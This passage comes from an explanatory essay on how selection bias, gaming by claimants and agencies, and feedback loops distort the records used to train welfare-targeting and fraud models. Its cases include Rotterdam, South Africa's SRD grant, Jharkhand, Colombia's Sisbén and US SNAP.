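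The same selection affects the records used to test a model, as D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution called contraction. Suppose one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and a stricter judge with similar cases releases 80. Contraction starts with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes the court knows, and removes the 10 whom the model rates as riskiest. If fewer of the remaining 80 missed their hearings than of the stricter judge's 80, the model and the lenient judge, who had already detained 10 people, have together done better than the stricter judge. This works for bail because courts release most defendants. It would be much less useful for tax audits, where even the busiest examiner leaves nearly every return unchecked.

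### Rotterdam's fraud model

Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model had most of these problems. It is unusually well documented because the city gave Lighthouse Reports the model file and the code behind it. The city also accidentally included some of the training data in the source code of a set of charts.

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. From 2017 to 2021 the city scored them with a model it had built with the consultancy Accenture, and in an average year it investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers. Some only had to show their bank statements, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes. The model was a gradient boosting machine made up of 500 small decision trees. Each tree was a chain of up to nine questions about a person, fitted to correct the mistakes of the trees before it. The model used 315 variables, including age, gender,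 neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on recipients' appearance. The label was "fraud" or "no fraud", but "fraud" included unintentional breaches of the rules.

The city told Lighthouse Reports that until 2021 it chose people for interviews at random, through themed investigations and with the risk model itself. A themed investigation might cover all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. The city put the results of all three methods into the training data, along with cases that began with anonymous tips.

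About half the people in the training data were labeled "fraud", compared with around 21% of people in a random sample. The odds of a violation were 1 to 1 in the training data and 21 to 79 in the random sample, so the formula above gives a $c_1/c_0$ of about 3.8. Someone who had broken a rule was nearly four times as likely to end up in the training data as someone who hadn't.

There is no reason to expect that ratio to be the same for every kind of person, because the cases came from such different sources. If it were the same, the scores would be too high, with a score of 50% corresponding to a real risk of 21%, but the ranking would not change. If it differs between groups, the ranking could be wrong too. Lighthouse Reports gives a hypothetical example in which tips uncover fraud more reliably than themed investigations do, and women enter the data mostly through tips. The model would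 then associate being a woman with fraud because of how the city had found the women. Nobody outside the city knows which groups this affected, since the journalists couldn't see how each person had entered the data.

The city's dataset included only 52people under 27, while a representative dataset of that size would have had about 880. Yet age was the most important variable in the model, with nearly three times the influence of the next one. A violation rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points when estimated from 52 people, compared with about 3 points for 880. That calculation assumes the 52 were typical of young recipients, which is doubtful if many of them came from tips or themed investigations. But scores also fell with age among older recipients, for whom there was far more data, so the 52 can't account for the whole effect of age.

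Lighthouse Reports measured disparities by comparing the scores of different groups and by changing one characteristic at a time while keeping the rest of each person's record the same. Here, a person is "flagged" if their score is among the highest 10% in the training data.

- Women were 1.25 times as likely to be flagged as men.
- Parents made up about 1.7 times as large a share of the flagged group as of the whole dataset. Most of this came from other things that parents have in common, because giving everyone one child and changing nothing else produced a factor of only 1.09.
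- People with financial problems were more than twice as likely to be flagged as people without them.
- When the journalists gave everyone poor Dutch, about 2.2 times as many people were flagged as when they gave everyone good Dutch.

Combinations of characteristics had larger effects. More than five times as many people were flagged in a copy of the dataset where everyone was a migrant mother as in a copy where everyone was a single Dutch man.

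A higher score doesn't prove a mistake, since some groups may break the rules more often. Finding out requires comparing each group's scores with its results in the random sample. Lighthouse Reports couldn't do this because the city withheld the labels and didn't identify the randomly chosen cases. The city had both, although its random sample may have been too small for some groups.

The model wasn't very accurate either. According to the city's own evaluation, it was 50% better than picking people at random. If that refers to the share of investigations that find violations, the model would have found them in 31 or 32 of every 100 people investigated, compared with 21 if people were picked at random. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed a plot of the model's hits against its false alarms, called it "essentially random guessing". If the city tested the model on the same mixture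 of cases it was trained on, the advantage may not have carried over to ordinary recipients.

Rotterdam retrained the model every year on new data, so later versions learned partly from cases that earlier versions had picked. It also changed the selection of variables four times. The code contained a script to test whether some groups were over-represented among the high scores, but the city confirmed that it had never used the script. Other internal tests found bias that the city couldn't remove, so it suspended the model in 2021. The city later accepted the overall findings of Lighthouse Reports, agreed that Dutch language skills were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background, and conceded that no version of the model could be completely free of bias. It was designing a replacement at the time but declined to share details.

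### People who never apply

Rotterdam could have fixed its sample by investigating more people chosen at random from its welfare rolls. But a random sample of the rolls would still leave out people who are entitled to welfare but have never claimed it.

South African figures put a lower bound on how many people the records leave out. The country's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month (about US$23) to adults under 60 with little or no income. The Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants challenged the grant's rules in court. *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), the judgment in that case, reports how many people the grant reached. The government had estimated that about 18.3 million people of the right age had incomes below the threshold. In March 2023, 14 million people applied, and the social security agency, SASSA,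 approved 8.3 million of them.

If the estimate of 18.3 million eligible people is right for that month, at least 4.3 million of them didn't apply, and more if some of the 14 million applicants were ineligible. At most 8.3 million eligible people were approved, so the exclusion error was at least 55%. A model trained on applications could predict SASSA's decisions perfectly and still not help find the eligible people who didn't apply.

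People who don't apply also differ from people who do. From April 2022 SASSA accepted applications only online, which the Treasury defended as a protection against fraud. The judge found that most people with too little to live on have no smartphone or computer, and that some live in places with a poor network. He rejected the government's argument that anyone without a smartphone could borrow one from a friend, a relative or their chief. The applicants in the data therefore tend to have better internet access than the people the grant is for. If the agency used those data to estimate where need was greatest, it would underestimate need in remote areas.

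Rule changes can distort comparisons over time in the same way. In April 2022 the government also cut the income threshold to R350 a month. Applications fell from more than 15.8 million in March to just over 8.1 million in April, and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. An analyst who measured hardship by applications would conclude that it had nearly halved in a month. The Treasury also cut the budget in line with the records, from R44 billion to R36 billion for 2023/24 and then to R33.6 billion, enough for about 8 million people. The judge held that the earlier underspending resulted from barriers in the regulations, not from a lack of eligible people.

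### Applicants blocked by old data

People who did apply could fail an automated check. SASSA checked each applicant against government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and against the applicant's bank account. The parties accepted that the databases were unreliable because the government didn't update them regularly. Someone who had lost her job might still appear in the unemployment insurance database, and SASSA would reject her without finding out why she was listed.

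The campaigners relied on a 2021 report by researchers at the Southern African Labour and Development Research Unit. Officials had told them the unemployment data were more than one to two years old. Given how often people move in and out of work, this suggested that SASSA was wrongly rejecting about 35% of eligible claimants, or 4.5 million out of 13 million, which would account for almost all the rejections at the time. The estimate is based on the age of the data and the turnover of jobs, and nobody had re-examined individual cases. But if it is even roughly right, the "rejected" label was close to useless for identifying people who were not poor enough to qualify.

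Appeal results don't reliably show whether the rejections were correct, because the regulations prohibited people from submitting any evidence on appeal that they hadn't given in the original application. An applicant who was wrongly listed as employed, for example, couldn't add a letter from her former employer. The campaigners told the appeal court that 99% of appeals failed, as Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*. In most systems a figure like that would suggest accurate decisions, but here it could also reflect the limit on evidence. The government conceded in the High Court that the appeal procedure was too narrow.

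The bank check caused a different problem because it counted any money that arrived in the account, and applicants were rejected if the total exceeded R624 in a month (the threshold since August 2022). Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) points out that a deposit could be a temporary loan or money received for somebody else. The judge ruled that "income" means money received regularly from work, business or investments. A woman who receives a single gift of R700 from a cousin still qualifies under that definition, but not under the government's. Her bank record is accurate either way, so whether the label "has income" is correct depends on who wins the lawsuit.

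In January 2025 the High Court declared both kinds of automated check invalid and ordered the government to accept applications at SASSA's offices. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026. *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the Treasury warned that expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year, while the judges questioned whether online applications unfairly shut out people without phones or digital skills. The court reserved judgment and had not ruled by 25 November, when about 8 million people were receiving the grant (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). The government has extended the grant until March 2028, and a planned permanent replacement is on hold until the court rules.

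(Even "approved" is an imperfect label for "helped". Both sides agreed in the High Court that between 10% and 15% of successful applicants didn't receive their money each month.)

### Fingerprints and savings in Jharkhand

Identity checks can remove eligible people who are already in a programme, and in the accounts their removal may look like a success against fraud. The best evidence comes from *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025), a study of biometric checks in India's largest social protection programme. In the state of Jharkhand, where the study took place, poor households buy subsidised food from licensed shops. Some shopkeepers had been diverting grain and recording it as sold. To stop this, the state began to require proof of identity, usually a fingerprint, for each purchase. It introduced the requirement earlier in some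 randomly chosen areas, so the researchers could compare them with the others.

Let $D$ be the value of the food that the state sends to the shops, $R$ the value that households receive and $L$ the value that goes missing. Then $D = R + L$, and any saving is

$$\Delta D = \Delta R + \Delta L,$$

where $\Delta$ stands for a reduction. The state's accounts contain only the total. If it sends 100 tonnes less, the accounts look the same whether shopkeepers had been stealing all 100 or whether 30 of the tonnes had been feeding families whose fingerprints the machine couldn't read. The researchers had to ask households what they had received.

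The fingerprint requirement alone did not reduce corruption, and households that had not previously registered an identity number lost about a tenth of their benefits. Savings came later, when the state began using electronic purchase records to decide how much food to send to each shop. Corruption then fell, but households also received less. Between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point during the reforms.

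So part of the recorded saving came from people not receiving food they were entitled to. The number of people affected doesn't show how much, because someone who missed one month of food counts the same as someone who missed a year. But that number is large enough that nobody should treat the whole saving as fraud prevented. In part, the second stage of the reform fed administrative records back into policy, since the state took a lack of recorded purchases as a sign that a shop needed less food.

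A predictive model could make the same mistake with individuals. A household that a shopkeeper invented has no purchases with a matching fingerprint, but neither does a real household whose fingerprints the machine rejects. If an analyst labelled all these households as fake, a model trained on those labels would partly detect worn fingerprints, which are common among old people and manual labourers.

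### People with thick files

Other people appear in the records more than their conduct warrants. Officials have many chances to notice a problem with anyone who sees a caseworker every week, as they do with the parents in Allegheny County who rely on public services. This can greatly increase how often such people appear in the records.

Suppose 10% of claimants have made an error, and each meeting with an official gives a 5% chance of noticing it. After $k$ meetings, the chance that somebody has noticed is $1 - 0.95^k$. For a claimant with two meetings a year this is about 10%, and for one with 20 meetings it is about 64%. If the office counts everyone else as clean, the recorded error rates are

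$$0.10 \times 0.0975 \approx 1.0\%, \qquad 0.10 \times 0.64 \approx 6.4\%.$$

The frequent visitors look more than six times as risky, although they make errors at the same rate as everyone else. (Real meetings aren't independent, since an official who missed something once may miss it again, so the true gap would probably be smaller.)

If the number of meetings is a column in the data, the model will use it, and its results on held-back records will improve. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* disputes the widespread belief that extra data can't hurt because an algorithm will use whatever is informative and discard the rest. That belief is reasonable if the label is correct. But suppose frequent visitors actually make fewer errors than people who rarely visit, 8% instead of 10%, perhaps because caseworkers help them with the forms. Their recorded rate is still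 about 5.1%, compared with 1.0% for the others. The model would have treated the two groups alike without the column, but adding it puts the group that makes fewer errors at the top of the list.

Rotterdam's model had dozens of variables about appointments and other contacts with the welfare office. These make over-recording plausible but don't prove it, because Lighthouse Reports had no labels to distinguish closer observation from more frequent violations. Some of the difference also has an innocent explanation. The law requires people on welfare to report changes in their finances and living situation. Someone who keeps moving between rented rooms and short jobs has more to report, so she is likely to have more appointments and more chances to make a mistake.

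Having little information on file can also be a disadvantage. In Rotterdam, caseworkers entered comments in fields such as "attitude" less often for people with poor Dutch. When the journalists built the profile of a young migrant worker, the missing comments raised his score slightly.

Deleting the appointment columns would help little, because related variables contain much of the same pattern and the labels would still come disproportionately from the people officials saw most.

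## Claimants, caseworkers and agencies that adapt to the rules

The distortions described so far can all arise without anyone trying to change a record, but once a score decides who gets health insurance, people have a reason to influence it. A claimant can hide her television from the interviewer, and an official can edit her answers afterwards. An agency that loses money when its error rate rises can find ways to record fewer errors. These are all forms of gaming, which means changing a record, or the behaviour behind it, to get a better decision or performance figure.

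### When changing a record pays

Computer scientists call the problem strategic classification. Suppose a person's true features are $x$, and she can make them appear as $x'$ at a cost $c(x,x')$. The cost may be money, effort, the risk of a penalty or doing without something she wants. Let $f$ be the agency's rule, equal to 1 if it grants the benefit and 0 if it refuses, and let $B$ be what the benefit is worth to her. She changes $x$ to $x'$ when

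$$B\,[f(x') - f(x)] > c(x,x').$$

In an invented example, families with a poverty score of 47 or less get a benefit worth $100, and lowering a score costs $20 a point. A family at 51 spends $80 to reach the limit, but a family at 52 doesn't try because reaching it would cost the full $100. If 1,000 families truly have each score, the records will show 5,000 families at exactly 47 and none from 48 to 51.

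Suppose half the families with a true score of 47 are poor, and the share falls by five percentage points with each extra point. Of the 5,000 families recorded at 47, 2,000 are poor, or 40%. A model trained on these records would underestimate the need of families who really score 47, because it can't distinguish them from families recorded at 47 whose true scores are higher.

If everyone faces the same cost, the agency can correct for this by lowering the limit to 43. Families with true scores up to 47 will then qualify, as the agency intended, although those with scores from 44 to 47 will have to spend money to look poorer. But costs usually differ, perhaps because some families know someone at the town hall.

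| Cost of lowering the score by a point | Highest true score that gets in, limit 47 | Highest true score that gets in, limit 43 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 56 | 52 |
| $20 | 51 | 47 |
| $40 | 49 | 45 |

Under the lower limit, a poorly connected family with a true score of 46 loses the benefit, while a well-connected family with a true score of 52 keeps it. No single limit works for both, and the recorded score now partly measures connections.

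Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, credit early work on the problem to Hardt and colleagues, who showed in 2016 that finding a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable in general but feasible under certain assumptions about how hard it is for people to change what the rule measures. That research was theoretical and doesn't establish how much people change, or whether they change their circumstances or only what they report, which are empirical questions.

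### Hidden televisions in Indonesia

Every three or four years, Indonesia sends interviewers to about 25 million households to ask about their housing and possessions, and uses the answers in a proxy means test. For *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (2020), Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues persuaded the government to add randomly assigned questions to the 2015 round. The form asked whether the household had a flat-screen television in some provinces, and about the number of rooms in the others. A second pair of questions covered mobile-phone SIM cards and modern toilets. The government didn't use the new answers to select recipients, but households had no way of knowing that.

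About six months later, a separate national survey asked about all four items. Households in the television provinces were 15% less likely to report owning a flat-screen set. To find out whether households had stopped buying televisions or just stopped reporting them, the researchers obtained sales figures from a market-research firm that covered 85% to 90% of the market. Sales had not fallen to match, and the researchers estimate that at least 96% of the drop came from reporting. The other three questions had no detectable effect on what households reported, and the television effect had disappeared a year later.

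The later survey had no connection with benefits. Governments fit proxy means tests to such surveys because respondents supposedly have no reason to lie. In this case, however, gaming spread from the benefit registry to data that an analyst would have considered clean.

The distortion was small, however. About 11% of Indonesian households owned a flat-screen television, so out of 1,000 households, 110 would own one and some 17 of those would deny it. Adding those 17 to the 890 households that really had none would hardly change that group's average consumption. The effect on the 93 who admitted owning one could be larger. If the 17 were mostly near the eligibility limit, the remaining owners would be richer than owners in general. A model would then associate televisions with too much wealth and overestimate the income of a poor owner who answered honestly. This is only a possibility, because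 the experiment didn't identify who hid their televisions.

### A poverty score in the hands of local officials

Someone who handles a whole town's answers can do much more damage than a household, which controls only its own. Colombia's first Sisbén census, which ran from 1994 to 2003, gave each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, and urban families at 47 or below could get subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the software that calculated the score, but municipalities ran the interviews and processed the answers.

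Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the records of about 18 million people in urban Colombia. In the early years, many people thought that an interview was enough to qualify, and municipalities conducted unusually many interviews around mayoral elections. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the scoring formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, far fewer people had scores just above 47 than just below it, and the gap grew over the following years.

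A recession in 1999 wouldn't explain a jump at exactly 47, even if it made more people poor. Camacho and Conover found no jump when they applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which respondents had no benefit to gain. The formula itself doesn't produce more scores just under the limit either. They counted the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found that the number giving each score changes smoothly around 47.

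They then recalculated each family's score from its recorded answers. Most of the results matched the recorded scores, and they showed the same jump at 47. So the people manipulating the scores had mostly changed the answers, from which the software then calculated the score. An analyst who checks whether the answers and the score agree would therefore find little wrong.

Some of the manipulated records could be identified by their repeated answers. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. They all had the same schooling, earnings and possessions and a score of 31, and the same person had entered their data. Across the country, Camacho and Conover found around 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% scored below the eligibility limit, compared with half the people in the 1993 survey.

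Claimants also gamed the census, and there were stories of families hiding assets or borrowing children. But households acting separately could hardly have produced matching answers for 45,000 people. The jump was also larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, and this pattern appeared only in interviews from the six months before an election. This suggests that politicians seeking votes were responsible for the jump.

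Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified. The cost came to about 7% of the health and social security budget. If the estimate is right, the 415,000 obvious cases are a small part of the total, and most of the altered records look ordinary.

Suppose a government later trains a model to locate poverty from satellite images or phone use, with "47 or below" as the label for poor. If everyone who should have qualified was also on the list, about a quarter of the people labelled poor would have that label because their scores were changed. The changes were more common in closely contested towns, so the model would tend to predict poverty there. An analyst who measured the effect of health insurance by comparing families at 46 with families at 48 would have a related problem, since many of the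 families at 46 might differ mainly in having political friends.

Camacho and Conover ask whether the manipulation was necessarily bad, since officials lowered scores and did not raise them. Proxy means tests miss many poor households, so an official who lowered a destitute family's score may have corrected a mistake, and the false record would then be the better label. Camacho and Conover think allocation by political connections was probably wasteful, but the registry alone doesn't show which families deserved the lower scores.

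### Agencies that grade their own errors

The US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps, has the kind of data that Rotterdam needed. States draw a random sample of households on the programme, reviewers decide each case again, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) checks some of the reviews. These decisions would be nearly ideal labels for a model that predicts payment errors, provided the reviewers had no interest in the result.

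USDA paid bonuses to the states that reported the lowest and the most improved error rates, and it could fine states whose rates stayed high. In a settlement with the U.S. Department of Justice, Virginia admitted that from 2010 it had employed a consultant, Julie Osnes, to lower its rate. Her firm trained reviewers to "use whatever means necessary" to find a decision correct instead of recording an error. According to the USDA Office of Inspector General (2021), reviewers in Wisconsin gave extra scrutiny to cases with errors in the hope of overturning the finding or dropping the case, and left verifying information out of the documents that USDA would see.

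If reviewers recheck only the cases where they found an error, they will remove some false errors but never discover the real errors they missed, so the recorded error rate will fall even if every check is honest.

In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 cases, 100 contain errors. Reviewers drop 20 of those as impossible to complete and reclassify another 20 as correct. They report 60 errors in 980 cases, or 6.1%, although the true rate is 10%. In the earlier notation, dropping cases makes $c_1$ smaller than $c_0$, and reclassifying them raises the missed-case rate $b$. A model trained on the sample would underestimate everyone's risk. It would also rank people wrongly if some errors are easier to explain away than others. For example, if reviewers can always find an excuse for a miscalculated casual wage, the model will learn that casual workers' payments are usually right.

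A nationwide audit by USDA's inspector general led to the investigation. Virginia agreed to pay over $7 million and Wisconsin nearly $7 million. Alaska settled with the U.S. Department of Justice over bonuses for 2010 to 2013, and Texas and Louisiana also settled. Osnes and her firm agreed to pay $751,571 to resolve the allegations against them, according to *Consultant Agrees to Pay $751,571 to Settle False Claims Act Liability*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Washington. The Northside Sun, a Mississippi newspaper, puts the total from six states at $41 million. It also reports that Mississippi paid Osnes $463,000 for her services and must repay another $5 million.

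The USDA Food and Nutrition Service, which runs SNAP, says it suspended its annual error-rate reporting after identifying concerns in 2014. The national rate was 3.66% for 2014 and 6.30% for 2017, when reporting resumed after USDA had tightened the reviews. Nobody reviewed the old samples again, so some of the increase may have been real. But an analyst who joined the two periods would see the error rate rise by 72% and might attribute the rise to whatever else had changed in the meantime.

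States will soon have more money at stake. Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025, a state must pay part of the cost of its SNAP benefits from October 2027 if its error rate is 6% or more. The share is 5% for rates from 6% to just under 8%, 10% for rates from 8% to just under 10%, and 15% for rates of 10% or more. A state that distributes $2 billion a year would owe nothing at 5.9% and $100 million at 6.1%. For the first year, states can choose between their 2025 and 2026 rates, so reviewers have already made many of the decisions that will determine the bills. The law also delays the payments for states with rates above about 13.3%, so a state just below that line could save money by recording more errors.

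The law gives states a reason to make fewer real mistakes as well, and many will presumably try. But the rate covers only households that receive SNAP, so it leaves out wrongful refusals. A state could lower its rate by demanding so many documents that people with irregular incomes give up. The reviews would then be accurate, but a model trained on them would have few examples of the people who gave up.

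### Job training and the easiest applicants

An agency can also improve its figures by choosing whom to serve, without altering any records. Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, the US government rewarded local training centres according to how many trainees found jobs and how much they earned. It did not measure how they would have done without the training.

Suppose a training centre has one place and two applicants. Training would raise the first applicant's chance of finding work from 80% to 85%, and the second's from 20% to 50%. The second would gain six times as much, but the first is more likely to count as a success in the centre's results. A model trained to predict "found a job" among past trainees would also recommend the first. If centres had picked the most motivated people by their own judgement, the model would also overestimate the prospects of other applicants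 with the same recorded features.

The evidence that centres picked easy cases to meet their targets is mixed. James Heckman, Carolyn Heinrich and Jeffrey Smith concluded in *The Performance of Performance Standards* (2002) that centres responded to the targets, but that the gains or losses from picking easy cases were small. At a centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, Heckman, Smith and Christopher Taber found that caseworkers tended to favour less employable applicants despite the targets, apparently because they wanted to help them. More worrying for model training, the 2002 paper also found that the short-term results the government rewarded were only weakly, and sometimes negatively, related to the programme's long-term effects. Even a centre that never gamed its targets would therefore have recorded poor labels for who benefits from the programme.

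### Putting the cost of gaming into the model

If designers know how easily people can change each feature, they can allow for it before deploying the model. Björkegren and colleagues developed a way to do this and tested it in Kenya.

They start with a linear rule that pays person $i$ an amount $\alpha + \beta' x_i$, where $x_i$ lists her behaviours and $\beta$ holds the weight on each. Let $x_i^0$ be her behaviour when nothing depends on it. For a single behaviour, they assume that a change of size $d$ costs her $\tfrac{1}{2}c\,d^2$. Each extra unit earns her $\beta$ and costs her $c\,d$, so she keeps going until the two are equal, which happens at $d = \beta/c$. With several behaviours, the costs form a matrix $C_i$, and her behaviour under the rule is

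$$x_i^* = x_i^0 + C_i^{-1}\beta.$$

Ordinary regression picks the weights that best fit $x_i^0$, as if nobody will react. The "strategy-robust" version picks the weights that will fit best after people have reacted:

$$\min_{\alpha,\,\beta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[\,y_i - \alpha - \beta'\!\left(x_i^0 + C_i^{-1}\beta\right)\right]^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the payment the designer would make if she knew the truth about person $i$. Because $\beta$ appears twice, a larger weight on a behaviour also makes people distort it more. If everyone has the same costs, everyone shifts by the same amount and the constant $\alpha$ absorbs the shift, just as lowering the limit from 47 to 43 did. If costs differ in ways the designer can't see, the method generally puts less weight on whatever is easy to change. The exception is when the people she wants to reach are also the ones who find it easiest to adapt,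 since their effort is then informative and the weight can go up.

To estimate how hard it is to change each behaviour, Björkegren and colleagues recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. Lenders in Kenya already use this kind of data to score borrowers. In some weeks participants received a flat payment, so that the app would record their normal behaviour. In others the app paid them for one randomly chosen action, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. The number of texts they sent was 49 times as responsive to payment as the number of people they called during working hours. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change behaviour as someone at the 10th.

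In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, to people whose phone use resembled that of, for example, a high earner. The standard rule for this task deducted 0.395 cents for every text sent. With the estimated cost of 0.035, the formula predicts that an average participant would send about 11 fewer texts a week. The robust rule deducted only 0.107 cents per text, which gives a predicted drop of about three. It gave outgoing calls, which are harder to fake, nearly the same weight as the standard rule did.

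Participants faced either the standard or the robust rule, and the app either hid the rule or showed its weights and an earnings calculator. The table gives the typical gap (root mean squared error), across all tasks, between what the app paid people and what it would have paid if it had known their true characteristics.

| Rule | Secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

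Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Error would rise by 9.3% if an agency switched from a secret standard rule to a disclosed robust one.

This is good evidence that the method can work, but the predictions were weak. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, and the average payment was under $4, so even the best rule was often far off. For the income task alone, the difference between the two disclosed rules was too small to distinguish from chance. The behavioural model also overestimated the threat, predicting an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rules. Most importantly for public programmes, participants could only change how they used their own phones. Someone who edits other people's answers at a town hall faces very different obstacles and risks, which an agency can't easily measure by paying its staff to falsify answers.

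Many organisations rely on secrecy and frequent retraining instead. In one of Björkegren and colleagues' simulations, a standard rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people reacted to it. Retraining on the new behaviour brought the error down to about 1,490, but the next round sent it back to about 4,200, and the rules were still alternating after a thousand rounds. The robust rule's error was about 7. They chose these numbers to show how badly retraining can go, and in other cases it settles down. (The theory of performative prediction covers the general problem of models that change their own data.)

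### Real improvement and secret rules

Agencies want claimants to adapt in some ways. If a fraud model treats late payslips as a warning sign and claimants learn to send them on time, the office calculates more payments correctly. Lateness may then stop predicting errors because there are fewer errors to predict, although in the data this looks like gaming. To tell real improvement from gaming, the agency needs a measurement that claimants can't influence, such as the television sales in Indonesia.

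The estimator tested in Kenya doesn't make this distinction. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) state in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, that their model leaves out behaviour that itself changes the outcome, such as a student studying harder for a test. If an agency applied the method to such behaviour, it could reduce the reward for something it wants to encourage.

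The point is weaker for poverty scores, though, because a household improves its chances by looking poorer. If it does so by really changing how it lives, it may go without a phone, livestock or a decent toilet. Banerjee and colleagues note that a household that fully understood Indonesia's test would face the equivalent of a 15% tax on its consumption. They found no sign that people bought fewer televisions or SIM cards as a result, although their estimates for SIM cards were less precise. One likely reason is that Indonesia, like most governments with proxy means tests, keeps the formula secret even from most officials.

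Colombia's experience is the best argument for keeping the formula secret, since the jump at 47 appeared within months of the formula's release. The government introduced a new questionnaire and a secret formula in 2003, but Camacho and Conover cite later research that found individuals manipulating the new census as well. People can usually guess which answers count because the interviewer has to ask the questions, and in Indonesia people hid televisions that weren't in the formula.

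Keeping the rules secret also fails against anyone patient enough to experiment. Björkegren and colleagues describe a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards over several months to work out how a digital lender approved loans, then took $30,000 in one day. Honest people may fare worse under secret rules. When the Kenyan app offered participants money for acting like a high earner without explaining how, they tended, if anything, to change their behaviour in the wrong direction.

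People also can't challenge a calculation they can't see. In Kenya's health-insurance scheme, where owning a radio can raise a family's premium, Lighthouse Reports had to reconstruct the formula to establish how often it overcharged the poor. Some of those families might have noticed sooner if they had known the weights. The 9.3% loss of accuracy in the Nairobi experiment gives a rough idea of how much disclosure might reduce accuracy, though people with months to practise and more than $10 at stake might game a rule harder.

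It matters who can change the data, as well as whether the formula is published. Colombia gave the formula to the municipal governments that processed the answers, and their political leaders faced elections. If an independent body had entered the data and rechecked a random sample of homes, inventing matching answers for 45,000 people would have been much harder, even if claimants had also known the formula.

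## Feedback loops in benefit targeting and fraud control

An agency can distort its own records even if nobody games them. If it uses a score to choose which claims to check, and later adds the results to its training data, the old score affects which examples are used to train the new one. The agency then uses the new score to choose the next claims to check, creating a feedback loop. Rotterdam repeated this cycle every year when it retrained its fraud model. Even a first model can reflect earlier choices. Amsterdam trained its welfare-fraud model on past investigations, so, as Lighthouse Reports points out, the model may reflect the biases of the caseworkers who carried them out.

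### Two identical districts

A hypothetical agency serves two districts, East and West, with the same number of claims and the same 10% error rate. It can check 1,000 claims a year, and out of habit it checks 600 in East and 400 in West. If investigators catch every error in the claims they check, they can expect to find 60 errors in East and 40 in West. An analyst who counts the findings will conclude that East has 60% of the errors, so the agency will check 600 claims there again the next year.

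Let $s_t$ be East's share of the checks in year $t$, and let $p_E$ and $p_W$ be the true error rates. If the agency divides next year's checks in proportion to this year's findings, East's share will be about

$$s_{t+1} = \frac{s_t\,p_E}{s_t\,p_E + (1-s_t)\,p_W}.$$

When the two rates are equal, they cancel, so $s_{t+1} = s_t$. The 60/40 split persists in expectation, however long the agency collects data. Actual counts vary by chance. A year with 67 findings in East and 35 in West would move the split to about 66/34, and nothing would tend to move it back.

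If the rates differ, the loop exaggerates the difference. With 11% in East and 10% in West, the ratio of East's checks to West's grows by a tenth every year. If the checks were split evenly at first, East would get about 72% of them after ten years and 92% after 25, although it has only 52% of the errors.

The loop is faster if the agency sends every check to the district with more findings. East then gets all 1,000 checks in the second year, which produce about 100 findings, and the new data include nothing from West. If West's error rate later doubled, the records wouldn't show it.

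So far the analyst has ignored the claims that turned out to be correct. In the first year, investigators cleared 540 claims in East and 360 in West. If the agency records these clearances and divides the errors found by the claims checked, it gets an error rate of 10% in both districts and can split the next round of checks evenly. It can't calculate these rates from a database that lists only the errors found.

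Clearances are less useful if the agency always checks where the estimated rate is highest. Suppose it has made only 20 checks in West and by chance found no errors, which would happen about 12% of the time. Its estimate for West is zero, so it never checks there again, and the estimate never changes.

### The urn model

Researchers first studied such loops in predictive policing, where software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated how PredPol, a system used by police in Los Angeles and other US cities, would direct officers looking for drug crime in Oakland, California. For comparison, they used public-health data to create a synthetic population of likely drug users. The software repeatedly sent officers back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved far from the estimated pattern of drug use.

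*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explained the result with an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in district A and black balls for those in district B. Each day the police draw a ball at random, put it back, and send their one officer to the district it stands for. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour. The chance of finding a crime is $\lambda_A$ in district A and $\lambda_B$ in district B.

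When the two rates are equal, the share of red balls settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. An urn that starts with 60 red and 40 black will usually end up between 50% and 70% red, while one that starts with three red and two black could end up almost anywhere. In both cases the final share depends on the old records and on luck, and the police never learn that the districts are the same.

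When the rates differ, the loop runs away. With $n_A$ red and $n_B$ black balls in the urn, the chance that the next ball added is red is

$$\frac{n_A\lambda_A}{n_A\lambda_A + n_B\lambda_B}.$$

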